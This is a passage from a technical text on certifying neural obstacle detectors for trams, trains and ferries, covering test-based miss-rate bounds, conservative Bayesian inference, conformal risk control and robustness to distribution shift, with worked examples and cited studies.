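Every miss raises the limit, to about $4.7/n$ after one and $6.3/n$ after two, so a freight train with one miss needs about 4 million demands. If engineers retrain the network to remove the miss, they can't keep the earlier results, because test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

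Gleirscher and colleagues avoid needing 2.5 million demands by combining channels. Showing that one channel misses at most 2 per cent of obstacles takes only 149 demands without a miss. The combined figure then depends on whether the channels fail independently.

### Why frames from one journey do not count separately

Suppose dirt on the lens makes a tram's detector miss everyone on one journey in 100, and the detector misses nobody on the other 99. With 100 encounters per journey, the true miss rate is 1 per cent. If engineers record 50 journeys, there is a 60 per cent chance that all have a clean lens. If the engineers then treat their 5,000 encounters as independent, they will conclude that the miss rate is at most 0.06 per cent, about 17 times too low. If they count journeys instead, the limit is 6 per cent, which is above the true rate.

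Counting each video frame would make the error even worse, because extra frames reveal nothing more about how often the lens gets dirty.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give a typical justification for assuming that tests are independent, which is that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. A freight train that meets an obstacle every 12 hours comes closer to meeting these conditions than a tram that passes 20 people an hour in the same rain. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao drop the assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. They find that wrongly assuming independence sometimes matters little but can produce dangerously optimistic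 claims.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a car's safety monitor, rather than each camera sample, as one demand. They acknowledge that successive decisions are only approximately independent. For example, their invented log lists six consecutive decisions as the distance to an object falls from 24.6 m to 20.9 m, which takes about half a second at the logged closing speed. Under the definition of a demand used for the targets above, all six would belong to a single encounter.

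The bound also assumes that engineers notice every miss. A detector's own log has no entry for a pedestrian it never reported, so the labels must come from another source, such as people who review the video. False alarms are also hard to identify, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary. They also warn that logs that record failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

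### What prior knowledge can save

An assessor may have reasons besides test results to trust a system, such as a careful development process. Bayesian inference combines these reasons with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to specify a complete probability distribution for the miss rate before testing. Few assessors could justify one, and when tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the distribution's exact shape.

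Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only that the miss probability is at most some very low value $\varepsilon$ with prior confidence $\theta$. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result. After $n$ demands without a miss, the confidence that the miss probability is at most $p$ is at least

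$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

This worst case assumes that a good detector's error rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ and that a bad detector's is just above $p$, which makes the bad one hard to identify.

The table shows the number of demands needed for 95 per cent confidence in $p = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, assuming that $\varepsilon$ is one tenth of $p$.

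| Prior confidence that the detector is ten times better than required | Demands needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.8 million |
| 50 per cent | 2.7 million |
| 80 per cent | 1.4 million |
| 90 per cent | 0.7 million |
| 94 per cent | 0.2 million |

These figures are only roughly comparable with the 2.5 million from the plain test, because here 95 per cent is the probability that the miss rate is below the limit, given the assessor's prior belief. The table still shows that prior knowledge saves a lot of testing only when the assessor is almost certain before the test begins. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level, but someone has to justify that confidence.

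That is hard for a neural detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. But verifying that a tram stops on command provides no evidence that its camera will detect a pedestrian.

A single miss can also cancel the saving from prior knowledge. Suppose the prior confidence is 90 per cent and no detector can have a miss probability below $10^{-8}$. With one miss, the requirement rises from 0.7 million to about 4.7 million demands, which is more than the 4 million needed without prior knowledge. A nearly perfect detector would hardly ever miss, so the miss is strong evidence against the assessor's original belief.

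### Conformal prediction

The test bound takes the detector as it is. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the detector's output until errors are as rare as the engineer wants, on average. The version most common in perception, split conformal prediction, keeps a calibration set of labelled data apart from the training data. To make predicted boxes large enough, engineers proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on $n$ calibration objects.
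2. For each object, record how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole true box.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and pick the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.
4. In operation, extend every box by that many pixels on each side.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 950th smallest number. The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and operating data would not change their joint distribution. The number for the next object is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the 50 largest. This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, although a poor detector needs a larger margin.

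### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction handles errors that either happen or do not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. One example is the share of pedestrians in an image that the detector misses, for which $B = 1$. Let $\lambda$ be the adjustment, with larger values being more cautious, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$. The method uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

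$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With $n = 999$, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the left-hand side is the summed loss plus 1, divided by 1,000, so the summed loss can be at most 49. In the following hypothetical case, each calibration example is one encounter with one pedestrian, and the adjustment lowers the detector's confidence threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians missed, out of 999 | (Misses + 1) / 1,000 |
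|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 0.084 |
| 0.4 | 62 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.032 |

Of these four thresholds, the method selects 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 would also meet the limit, but it would produce more false alarms.

The extra $B$ is the largest possible loss, which the method assumes for the next encounter. If the average loss over all 1,000 encounters is at most 0.05 under that assumption, it is also at most 0.05 with the actual loss. Exchangeability makes the new encounter equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss cannot exceed the average. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the method is only slightly conservative. When the losses are independent and change smoothly enough with $\lambda$, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, or 0.048 in this example.

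Even with no calibration losses, the left-hand side is $B/(n+1)$, so $\alpha$ cannot go below that. With 999 encounters, the lowest possible target is 0.1 per cent. A target of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ would take about 833,000 encounters without a miss. That is a third of the number the plain test needs, but the guarantee is weaker because it does not hold with 95 per cent confidence.

The choice of calibration examples matters as much as their number. Image-based versions of the method usually assign zero loss to images without objects, so if half the calibration images show an empty street, an average loss of 5 per cent allows an average loss of 10 per cent on the images with pedestrians. To bound the miss rate per demand, engineers should calibrate only on demands.

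### Railway signals

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies these methods to railway light signals seen from the driver's cab. The French team, which included members from the national railway SNCF, used 1,395 images from videos of 25 French lines. They chose DiffusionDet, a detector that starts from random boxes and refines them, because it performed far better than the alternatives on a validation set. They then calibrated it on 700 images to cover 90 per cent of detected signals completely.

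Before calibration, the predicted box contained the whole signal in 10.6 per cent of cases. Adding a fixed margin in pixels raised this to 92.1 per cent on the test images, and adding a margin proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4 per cent. The proportional margins were 37 per cent of the box's height at the top and just over 20 per cent on each of the other sides, which more than doubled the box's area.

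The 90 per cent applies only to signals that the detector found, so a detector that missed half of all signals could still meet this target.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters in a larger study of 3,414 images from 41 lines. It compared three detectors, two of them with and without extra training on railway images. One set of margins covered only detected signals, as before. Another used conformal risk control and counted a missed signal as an error unless an enlarged box nearby covered it. The table shows how many times wider and higher the boxes became, on average, for a target of 10 per cent error and a fixed margin in pixels.

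| Detector | Detected signals only | Missed signals included |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | Impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, extra training | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, extra training | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m looks best in the first column because it placed boxes precisely around the few signals it reported, but it is the worst when misses are counted. For two detectors, no margin could reach the target, because enlarging boxes does not help in images where the detector produced none. The study kept the confidence threshold at 0.3, and a lower threshold might have produced some boxes to enlarge.

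Where the target could be met, the measured error was 9 to 10 per cent for DiffusionDet and YOLOv5m and 12 per cent for DETR. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images, chance could explain why DETR exceeded the target.

The data probably make the task look easier than it is. Andéol and colleagues selected only video frames in which a detector with a low threshold found something, so the hardest signals are likely to be under-represented. They then labelled every visible signal by hand. They kept frames at least five seconds apart to avoid showing the same signal twice, but frames from one video still share a camera and often the weather. The sample size for a claim about a new line is therefore closer to 41 than to 3,414.

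Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach low enough error rates. Their rate of 10 per cent is ten times the target for regional trains.

### Controlling confidence, location and class together

A detector needs a confidence threshold, a margin around each box and a set of possible class labels. The best margin depends on which boxes pass the threshold, but ordinary conformal risk control sets only one of these at a time. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sequential Conformal Risk Control, which sets all three from the same calibration data.

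The method first calculates two confidence thresholds. The vehicle uses the more cautious one, which includes the term with $B$. The other omits this term and is used only to calibrate the next step, which finds the smallest margin and the smallest set of labels that meet their own error limits. The threshold that engineers would have chosen if the new image had been in the calibration set lies between these two. This makes it possible to treat the new image like any other in the proof without a second calibration set.

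The overall error limit is the sum of the separate limits. If the limits are 5 per cent for location and 5 per cent for class, the larger of the two losses is at most 10 per cent on average. A 2 per cent limit for the confidence step raises the total to 12 per cent. Engineers must choose the limits before they look at the calibration data.

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With the 10 per cent limit on location and class, the best settings for each component produced a measured error between 8.3 and 10 per cent. The results depended heavily on how the software matched predicted boxes to objects, as the table shows for the detector DETR.

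| Boxes matched to objects by | Boxes per image | Box enlargement | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Position and class | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

The small enlargement of 1.06 and the single label per box come from different rows, so a user cannot have both. In the most balanced row, boxes are 40 per cent wider and higher, and each has almost nine possible labels. On a harbour ferry, such a list would often leave it unclear whether another vessel is under sail or under power.

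COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so most of the 26 boxes are duplicates or false alarms. The guarantee does not limit the number of such boxes or require a separate box for each pedestrian. The confidence step only checks that the image contains enough boxes, wherever they are. The location step may then enlarge the box around a parked car until it covers the person next to it. A tram might brake correctly for that box, but its estimate of the person's position would be poor.

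Bounding misses and false alarms together is difficult because lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise again as the output becomes more cautious, conformal risk control can leave the expected loss close to its maximum, $B$. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that if engineers choose from a fixed list of $m$ thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For $m = 100$ thresholds and $n = 999$ encounters, this is about 0.07, which is larger than a 5 per cent target, so the result is useful only with much larger calibration sets.

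### What an average leaves out

The expected loss in conformal risk control is an average over both calibration sets and future encounters. If engineers repeated the calibration many times in the example with 999 pedestrians, the true miss rate would exceed 5 per cent almost half the time, and 6.2 per cent about one time in twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues observed a similar spread when they calibrated a medical image model on 1,000 images with a 10 per cent target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average error was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

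To be 95 per cent confident that their own calibration gives a true miss rate of at most 5 per cent, engineers can allow only 38 misses out of 999 instead of 49. A safety case should use this stricter limit, because an operator calibrates the detector once and then runs the whole fleet on the result.

The average over encounters can also hide a high miss rate in rare conditions. Suppose that 95 per cent of a tram's encounters with pedestrians happen in clear air, where the detector misses 2.5 per cent of pedestrians, and 5 per cent happen in fog, where it misses 52.5 per cent. The overall miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, so a guarantee of at most 5 per cent still holds.

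No amount of calibration data removes this problem completely. Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can guarantee an error rate for each individual image without further assumptions. Almost every image is unique, so the calibration set has no other examples of it for estimating the error rate.

### Calibrating each condition separately

Engineers can get closer to what passengers and pedestrians need by dividing encounters into groups, such as fog and clear air, and calibrating each group on its own data. The bound then applies to the average within each group. The tram in the example would need a much lower confidence threshold in fog, which would cause more false alarms there.

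Each group needs enough data of its own. The table gives the minimum number of encounters needed if the detector misses none of them. The last column uses the 729 combinations of operating conditions counted earlier.

| Permitted miss rate in each group | Per group, for a bound on average | Per group, with 95 per cent confidence | All 729 groups, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 | 59 | 43,000 |
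| 1 per cent | 99 | 299 | 218,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 999 | 2,995 | 2.2 million |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 833,000 | 2.5 million | 1.8 billion |

The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each group separately, so up to 36 of the 729 bounds could be expected to be wrong. For 95 per cent confidence that all 729 bounds are correct, a 1 per cent target takes about 954 encounters per group instead of 299.

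Rare conditions make data collection slow. If a cautious engineer counts each foggy evening as one sample, collecting 299 samples in a city with 15 foggy evenings a year would take 20 years.

Fewer, broader groups need less data. If each band, such as "rain" or "dark", forms its own group, there are only 18 groups, and one encounter can count towards several of them. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) applies risk control to overlapping groups, though its example concerns predictions of reoffending by race and sex. But separate bounds for rain and darkness do not cover rain after dark, and the ship detection tests showed that detection can be much worse in such combinations.

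Using a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing which group applies. A tram can switch to its fog threshold when a sensor detects fog, but no sensor can detect that a person the network is about to miss is a child. For groups defined by the obstacle, engineers therefore have to use the most cautious threshold for everyone, which causes more false alarms. If the network produces no candidate boxes in dense fog, no threshold meets the target there, but the operator at least knows that the tram must slow down or stop running in those conditions.

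## Extending a statistical bound to changed conditions

A bound calculated from one season's encounters holds in the next season only if conditions stay the same or engineers can limit how much they have changed. Suppose a tram's detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 15 per cent in fog. If 2 per cent of the demands in the calibration data occurred in fog, the overall miss rate is

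$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 15\% = 1.28\%$$

In a foggy November, fog accounts for 20 per cent of demands and the miss rate rises to 3.8 per cent. The guarantee of at most 2 per cent held under the calibration conditions but no longer holds. Engineers can correct it in several ways, and the less they know about November, the looser the corrected bound.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Engineers who know the new share of fog can count each calibration encounter more or less heavily, depending on how common its condition has become. The weight of a condition is its share of demands in operation divided by its share in the calibration data. Clear air gets a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and fog gets 0.20/0.02, or 10. Clear air contributed 0.98 percentage points to the old miss rate and fog contributed 0.30, so the new rate is

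$$0.82 \times 0.98\% + 10 \times 0.30\% = 3.8\%$$

Statisticians call this weight a likelihood ratio. For an encounter with features $x$, it is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the probability of those features in the calibration data and $q$ is their probability in operation.

Tibshirani and colleagues brought these weights into conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The ordinary method counts all calibration errors equally when it picks a safety margin. The weighted method gives calibration error $i$ the share

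$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new encounter and the sum runs over the calibration set. The new encounter has a share too, and because nobody knows its error yet, the method treats that error as infinite. It then goes through the errors from smallest to largest until their shares add up to $1-\alpha$, and uses the error at that point as the margin.

With 980 clear and 20 foggy calibration encounters, the weights add up to 1,000. A new foggy encounter has a weight of 10, so its share is 10/1,010, or 0.99 per cent. If the accepted error rate $\alpha$ is below that, the shares of the calibration errors add up to less than $1-\alpha$, and the margin becomes infinite, as *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains. Without weights, the margin would stay finite for error rates down to 0.1 per cent. A box with an infinite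 margin covers the whole image, so the tram would have to stop.

Weighting also makes the result less reliable, because it relies heavily on a few encounters. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

By this rule, the 1,000 encounters count as about 377. Some guarantees depend on the largest weight instead, which reduces the effective number further. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a largest weight of about 21, where such a bound effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. Dividing the tram's 1,000 encounters by their own largest weight would leave 100.

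The reweighted miss rate of 3.8 per cent for November is uncertain, mainly because the fog data cover only 20 encounters. The system missed three of them, a rate of 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 36 per cent. Even if the miss rate in clear air is exactly 1 per cent, the November rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.8 to 8 per cent.

### When the weights are wrong

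Weighted conformal prediction assumes covariate shift, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as a change in how common the inputs are while the relation between input and truth stays the same. The engineers also need to know the likelihood ratio. If they describe each encounter only as "clear" or "fog", the miss rate within each condition must stay the same. If November's fog is denser and the detector misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in it, the true miss rate is 6.8 per cent, but the reweighted estimate is still 3.8 per cent.

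The weights must also be shares of demands, but a fog sensor measures hours. If fog fills 20 per cent of the hours but halves the number of people in the street, only 11 per cent of demands occur in fog. Counting the pedestrians the detector reports would avoid this problem, but the detector misses a larger share of people in fog. If fog accounts for 20 per cent of demands, it accounts for only 17.7 per cent of reported pedestrians.

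An object type absent from the calibration data has no finite weight. Suppose rental scooters lying across the rails make up 1 per cent of November's demands but none of the calibration data, so their weight would be 0.01/0. If the detector misses all of them, the true miss rate is about 4.8 per cent, and no weighting of the pedestrians in the calibration set would show the difference.

### Worst-case bounds

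Engineers who cannot calculate weights can instead assume that the distribution of operating conditions lies within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The distributions within that distance form an ambiguity set, and the bound must hold for the worst of them.

Total variation distance is the smallest share of encounters that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. In the fog example it is 0.18, because fog gains 18 percentage points and clear air loses them. An engineer who knows only this number has to assume that the detector found every encounter that disappeared and misses every one that took its place. The bound is therefore

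$$1.28\% + 18\% = 19.3\%$$

which is five times the true rate.

The f-divergences are a family of distances that depend on how much more or less common each kind of encounter becomes:

$$D_f = \sum_x p(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

With $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, this is the chi-squared divergence, and in the fog example it equals $0.98 \times (0.82-1)^2 + 0.02 \times (10-1)^2$, or about 1.65. If $m$ is the miss rate in the calibration conditions and $D$ is the chi-squared limit, the worst possible miss rate is

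$$m + \sqrt{D\,m\,(1-m)}$$

or 15.7 per cent here. The next table shows how much each piece of knowledge is worth.

| What the engineers know about November | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Fog accounts for 20 per cent of demands, and the rate in each condition is unchanged | 3.8% |
| No kind of encounter is more than ten times as common as before | 12.8% |
| The rate in each condition is unchanged, but the share of fog is unknown | 15.0% |
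| The chi-squared divergence is at most 1.65 | 15.7% |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.18 | 19.3% |

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed a conformal method that keeps almost exactly the chosen error rate for every distribution within an f-divergence limit. The method requires a much stricter calibration target. To guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent under a chi-squared limit of 1.65, the detector may miss only about 0.14 per cent in the calibration conditions. According to *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), the limit applies to the distributions of the model's error scores. A change in the images that does not affect those scores, such as new paint on a parked van, therefore does not count towards the limit.

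The chi-squared divergence becomes infinite when operation includes something that never occurred in calibration, so no finite limit on it covers the scooters. Total variation is also an f-divergence, but it stays finite. If scooters make up 1 per cent of demands, they add 0.01 to the distance. The total variation bound is loose because it allows for such objects.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few encounters

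Neither distance accounts for how far the data move. If thin haze lowers every confidence score by 0.01, the total variation distance can reach its maximum of 1, because the new scores may include none of the old values. Wasserstein distances measure how far the data have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the strictest version, a radius of $\varepsilon$ means that no encounter's score moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This assumption suits thin haze, but a single new object with a confidence of zero can break it.

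A Lévy-Prokhorov ambiguity set allows both kinds of change. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes it with two parameters. The local parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how far each score may move, and the global parameter $\rho$ is the share of encounters that may change in any way. With $\rho = 0$ the set is a Wasserstein set, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ it is a total variation set.

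For a detector with confidence threshold $\tau$, let $m(\tau)$ be the share of calibration obstacles it misses. If every confidence score can fall by $\varepsilon$, the detector may also lose obstacles that scored up to $\tau + \varepsilon$, and in the worst case it misses all of the share $\rho$ as well:

$$\text{worst-case miss rate} = m(\tau + \varepsilon) + \rho$$

In the earlier example with 999 pedestrians, the detector missed 4.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, which met the 5 per cent target. If every score can fall by 0.1 and 1 per cent of encounters can change completely, the worst-case miss rate at 0.3 is the old miss rate at 0.4 plus 1 percentage point, or 7.2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduces the worst case to 5.9 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the worst case to 4.1 per cent, which meets the target but causes more false alarms. A small correction for sample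 size does not change this result.

Dense fog is too large a change for this approach. If it halves every confidence score, a score close to 1 falls by almost 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.5. The detector's miss rate was 8.3 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, so the bound exceeds 8.3 per cent even when the threshold is close to zero, and no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent.

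The global parameter must also be smaller than the target. For a regional train with a target of 1 per cent, the bound can allow for arbitrary changes in fewer than one demand in 100. For a freight train with a target of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, it can allow for them in fewer than one demand in 833,000.

### Results on shifted images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, with a target of including the correct label 90 per cent of the time. They added random noise to every test image from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (everyday photographs), and changed 1 to 5 per cent of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below the target as these changes grew. The Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-squared methods both stayed above it, but on MNIST the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were much smaller.

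This success depends partly on a number the team chose by hand. Converting pixel noise to $\varepsilon$ requires the fastest rate at which the score can change as the image changes. Estimates of that rate made the bound too loose, so the team used a fixed value of 2, which worked in all the tests. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works on those images, but they are not proofs.

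Aolaritei and colleagues also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images come from camera positions absent from the training data. This test is their closest to moving a ferry to another harbour. With well-chosen parameters, the method reached 90 per cent coverage using about seven of the 182 possible labels per image. But they found those parameters by measuring coverage on labelled images from the new positions, and an operator would not have such images before starting service in a new harbour.

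Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested larger changes. They calibrated an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on 49,000 others with simulated noise, motion blur or fog at five severities. The target was again 90 per cent, and they repeated the test 200 times with different calibration sets. The table shows results for the mildest motion blur.

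| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Typical number of labels | Trials that allowed all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, conformal | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guarantee on average | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guarantee for 90% of calibration sets | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
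| Lévy-Prokhorov, with a second Wasserstein margin | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

With ordinary conformal prediction, almost no calibration set gave the promised coverage under any type or severity of corruption. Under noise, the method's average coverage fell from 87 per cent at the lowest severity to 50 per cent at the highest. The other methods did better, but all degraded as severity grew. The Lévy-Prokhorov method in the fourth row kept its guarantee for all three corruptions only at the two lowest severities.

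Long and colleagues chose the Lévy-Prokhorov parameters to make the method in the third row reach 90 per cent at the lowest severity, so its success there is expected. The failures at higher severities are more informative, because an operator who sets a radius for light fog and then meets dense fog would also be using parameters chosen for milder conditions.

Long and colleagues also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later, assuming constant speed and direction. Changing the city from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference to the errors, 90 per cent of which were below 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. But a margin calibrated on vehicles driving straight ahead covered only 67 per cent of turning vehicles. To restore coverage, the methods had to increase the radius of the circle around each predicted position from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m, which is so large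 that a tram that had to avoid every circle could hardly cross a junction.

### Separating two causes of a coverage gap

The coverage gap is the difference between promised and actual coverage. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound it by

$$\sqrt{2L\left(\kappa\, W_{\text{input}} + \eta\, W_{\text{relation}}\right)}$$

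Here $W_{\text{input}}$ measures how far the inputs have shifted, and $W_{\text{relation}}$ how far the relation between input and truth has shifted. The factors $\kappa$ and $\eta$ depend on the model, and $L$ is the highest density of the model's error scores. The bound can be very loose. If $L$ is 2 and the expression in brackets is only 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 20 percentage points.

Weighting corrects for a shift in the inputs but not for a change in how the outputs depend on them. Xu and colleagues therefore train the model so that its errors are distributed similarly across several labelled datasets. In tests on six datasets covering airfoil noise, traffic speed and the spread of epidemics, the average coverage gap fell to 3.2 per cent, and the prediction sets were 37 per cent smaller than those of a worst-case method.

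In these tests, the new conditions were always an unknown mixture of the conditions in the training data. For a tram, this would cover a new mix of known weather but not an unfamiliar object. A gap of 3.2 percentage points would be more than three times the target for regional trains. On one of the traffic datasets, weighting alone gave worse coverage than no correction, so engineers should test their weights on labelled data before relying on them.

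### Choosing the radius

All these bounds require a limit on how far conditions may shift. Without one, the worst case is a month in which every obstacle is of a kind the detector misses, and the only valid bound is 100 per cent. Long and colleagues call it an open problem to estimate the limit from data and allow for the error in that estimate.

| Source of the limit | What it can limit | Main weakness |
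|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images from operation | Shares of measurable conditions, changes in appearance | Contains no record of misses |
| Labelled data from earlier seasons or other harbours | Changes in the miss rate of kinds seen before | Few seasons or harbours, and the next may be worse |
| Expert limits | Conditions the operator can measure and avoid | Little basis for a number for unforeseen objects |

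Unlabelled images are the easiest source to obtain. Engineers can use them to train a classifier to tell calibration images from operating images. If the classifier is right in a share $a$ of cases, given equal numbers of both, the total variation distance is at least $2a - 1$. In the fog example, a classifier that sees only whether an image is foggy can be right at most 59 per cent of the time, which gives the correct distance of 0.18.

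But this method gives a lower limit on the distance, and a safety bound needs an upper one. A poor classifier underestimates the shift. A very good one may identify November images from the bare trees nearly every time. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound is useless, even though bare trees may not affect detection at all. Engineers can avoid this by comparing only a few variables, such as visibility and light, but then they assume that nothing else affects detection.

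Engineers can use labelled data from earlier seasons or other harbours to measure how much the miss rate has changed. The sample size is the number of seasons or harbours. If an operator has measured the change in nine harbours, and a tenth is exchangeable with them, the chance of a larger change in the tenth than in any of the nine is at most 1 in 10. Reducing that limit to 1 in 100 takes 99 harbours. Seasons may not be exchangeable, because new types of vehicle and boat keep appearing.

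Xu and colleagues found that, on five of their six datasets, the Wasserstein distance between error scores tracked the coverage gap more closely than total variation did. The comparison of Boston with Singapore also shows that a new place can be a smaller change than a new manoeuvre in the same place, so a ferry operator should compare kinds of traffic as well as harbours.

Expert limits work best where the operator can enforce them. If the tram stops running when visibility falls below 300 m, nobody has to estimate the miss rate in denser fog. Robustness verification could in principle help with the local parameter by proving, for a sample of photographs, how far the detector's confidence can fall at any permitted fog density. Experts have much less evidence for estimating how often an unforeseen object will appear. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such objects are rarer than the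 misses permitted for the freight train, engineers would need 2.5 million demands without encountering one, the same number needed to test the detector directly.

Engineers should use weights for changes they can measure and keep the ambiguity set for the rest. In the fog example, reweighting gives a bound of 3.8 per cent. Allowing 1 per cent of demands to be of any kind raises the bound to 4.8 per cent. This allowance covers the scooters, and the bound is far below the 19.3 per cent from total variation alone. The operator still needs a monitor to flag inputs that fall outside the assumed limits.

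### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Unlabelled images can show that fog has become more common, but they cannot show a change in what a given image is likely to depict. Suppose a harbour camera records 98 clearly visible swimmers, all of whom the detector finds, and 1,000 faint grey spots, all of which it ignores. In April, two of the spots are swimmers' heads and the rest are small waves, so the detector misses two of 100 swimmers, or 2 per cent. In July, the camera records an identical set of images, but 40 of the spots are swimmers' heads, so the detector misses 40 of 138 swimmers, or 29 per cent.

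Any calculation that uses only the images gives the same answer in both months. If it gives 2 per cent, it is badly wrong in July. To be safe without further assumptions, it would have to count every grey spot as a swimmer, which gives a miss rate of 91 per cent. More images or a better classifier would not help, because the images do not show what differs between the two months.

This problem is worst where the image contains little information. A sharp photograph of a person 10 m away would be labelled as a person in any season, so the assumption behind weighting is plausible there. In fog, in glare or at long range, a few grey pixels could be a person, a post or a wave, and the odds depend on who is using the harbour that day. Changes in the labelling rules can have the same effect. If a new timetable brings trams closer to a crowded platform edge, the operator may start counting people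 there as obstacles, although they look the same as before.

Engineers need some labels from the new conditions to detect such a change, but even a small sample helps. If people check 100 randomly chosen grey spots, they should find about four swimmers on average in July, compared with 0.2 in April.

### Correcting the threshold from feedback

Adaptive methods use labels that arrive during operation. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes, it adjusts the permitted error level according to whether recent predictions contained the truth. The same rule can adjust a detector's confidence threshold directly:

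$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the detector missed the obstacle in demand $t$ and 0 if it found it, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 1 per cent and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.0495 and each success raises it by 0.0005. If fog arrives while the threshold is 0.3, six misses lower it to nearly zero.

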